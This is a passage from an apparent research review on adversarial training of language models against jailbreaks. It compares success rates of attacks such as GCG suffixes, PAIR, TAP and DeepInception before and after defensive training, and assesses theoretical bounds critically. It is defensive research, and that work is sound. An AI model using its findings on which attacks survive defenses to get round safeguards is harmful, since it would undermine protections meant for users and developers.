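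where $b_{\text{train}}$ and $b_{\text{test}}$ are the values of $b$ for the two lengths. This is always more than $2d$, but a model that ignores the prompt and always answers 0 has an error of only $d/2$, and no suffix can increase it. With the numbers above and test suffixes of length 40, the bound is 70 after training on length 10 and 32 after training on length 20, while always answering 0 gives an error of 5.

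The bound improves as $b_{\text{train}}$ approaches zero, and at zero the model ignores its examples completely. On unattacked prompts, the model's error in this example rises from 0.5 without adversarial training to 2.8 after training on length 20. The theorem gives a plausible mechanism for the transfer, but it doesn't show that the trained model is both robust and useful.

### Tests of the square-root rule on real models

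Fu and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of six lengths, from 5 to 50 tokens. They attacked each version with suffixes of eight lengths, from 5 to 120 tokens, using 100 harmful requests. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of suffixes up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

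When GCG was also the test attack, its success rate correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. This confirms that longer training suffixes lower the success rate and longer test suffixes raise it, but it is weak evidence for the square root, because the simple ratio $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$ would probably correlate with success too. The 48 points used to compute each coefficient also come from only six trained versions of a model, so they are not independent.

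The relation was less consistent for suffix attacks that were not used in training. On Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.58 for BEAST and 0.72 for GCQ, which search for suffixes differently from the training attack. On Llama-3-8B, it was 0.26 for BEAST and 0.0 for GCQ, neither statistically significant. Two other attacks showed little correlation on most models, mainly because they almost never succeeded after training.

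Results also differed for attacks that don't use suffixes. On Vicuna-7B, training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of DeepInception, which uses a human-written prompt, from 76% to zero. PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 42%, but was 55% after training on 50-token suffixes, so longer training suffixes did not help against PAIR. This is expected if the theorem's mechanism applies only to suffixes.

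Fu and Wang extend the simplified model to training on perturbed embeddings. Let $\varepsilon$ be the size of the embedding perturbations in training, and $\rho$ the distance by which the test attacker can move each of the last $M$ examples. If $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, their bound is

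$$R\le O\!\left(\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

Training with larger embedding perturbations reduces the bound for attacks on the inputs, which may explain why embedding training can protect against changes to tokens. But here too, the bound keeps falling as the perturbation size $\varepsilon$ grows, while the model's predictions shrink towards zero.

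Fu and Wang also penalize the variance of the singular values, because the bound suggests avoiding very large and very small ones. With the penalty, Vicuna-7B's win rate was 65.1%, compared with 36.7% without it, and attack success rates were slightly higher. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate was lower with the penalty, at 29.7% compared with 45.7%. The runs with the penalty also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, which could account for Vicuna's improvement. Varying the penalty's weight made little consistent difference.

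### Whether new attacks recombine old ones

Some researchers proposed in 2025 that new jailbreaks mostly recombine elements of earlier ones. If they are right, a developer could prepare for future attacks by training on many combinations of known elements. The share of inputs on which only the new attack succeeds, $\eta$, would then stay small for any attack built from those elements.

The experiments above support part of this idea. Training Zephyr-7B on persuasive rephrasings alone lowered PAIR's success rate from 97.5% to 15%, and that of TAP, a similar attack, from 85% to 5%. These attacks also rephrase requests, so they probably share elements with the training attack. GCG suffixes have little in common with persuasive language, and they still succeeded on 55% of requests. But shared elements are not always enough for the protection to carry over. *MixAT* reports that the same training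 lowered PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5-32B only from 97.5% to 92.5%.

Training on attacks separately may not protect against their combinations either. Tramèr and Boneh's image networks lost accuracy when an attacker combined weakened versions of two perturbations, even though the networks had been trained on both at full strength. On Zephyr-7B, fewer attacks succeeded after training on perturbed rephrasings than after training on perturbations and rephrasings separately, but the difference was only three requests out of 40.

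None of these tests shows that future attacks will contain only known elements. A more direct test would be to train a model on all attacks published before a given date, then run every later attack on it, including those unlike anything in the training data.
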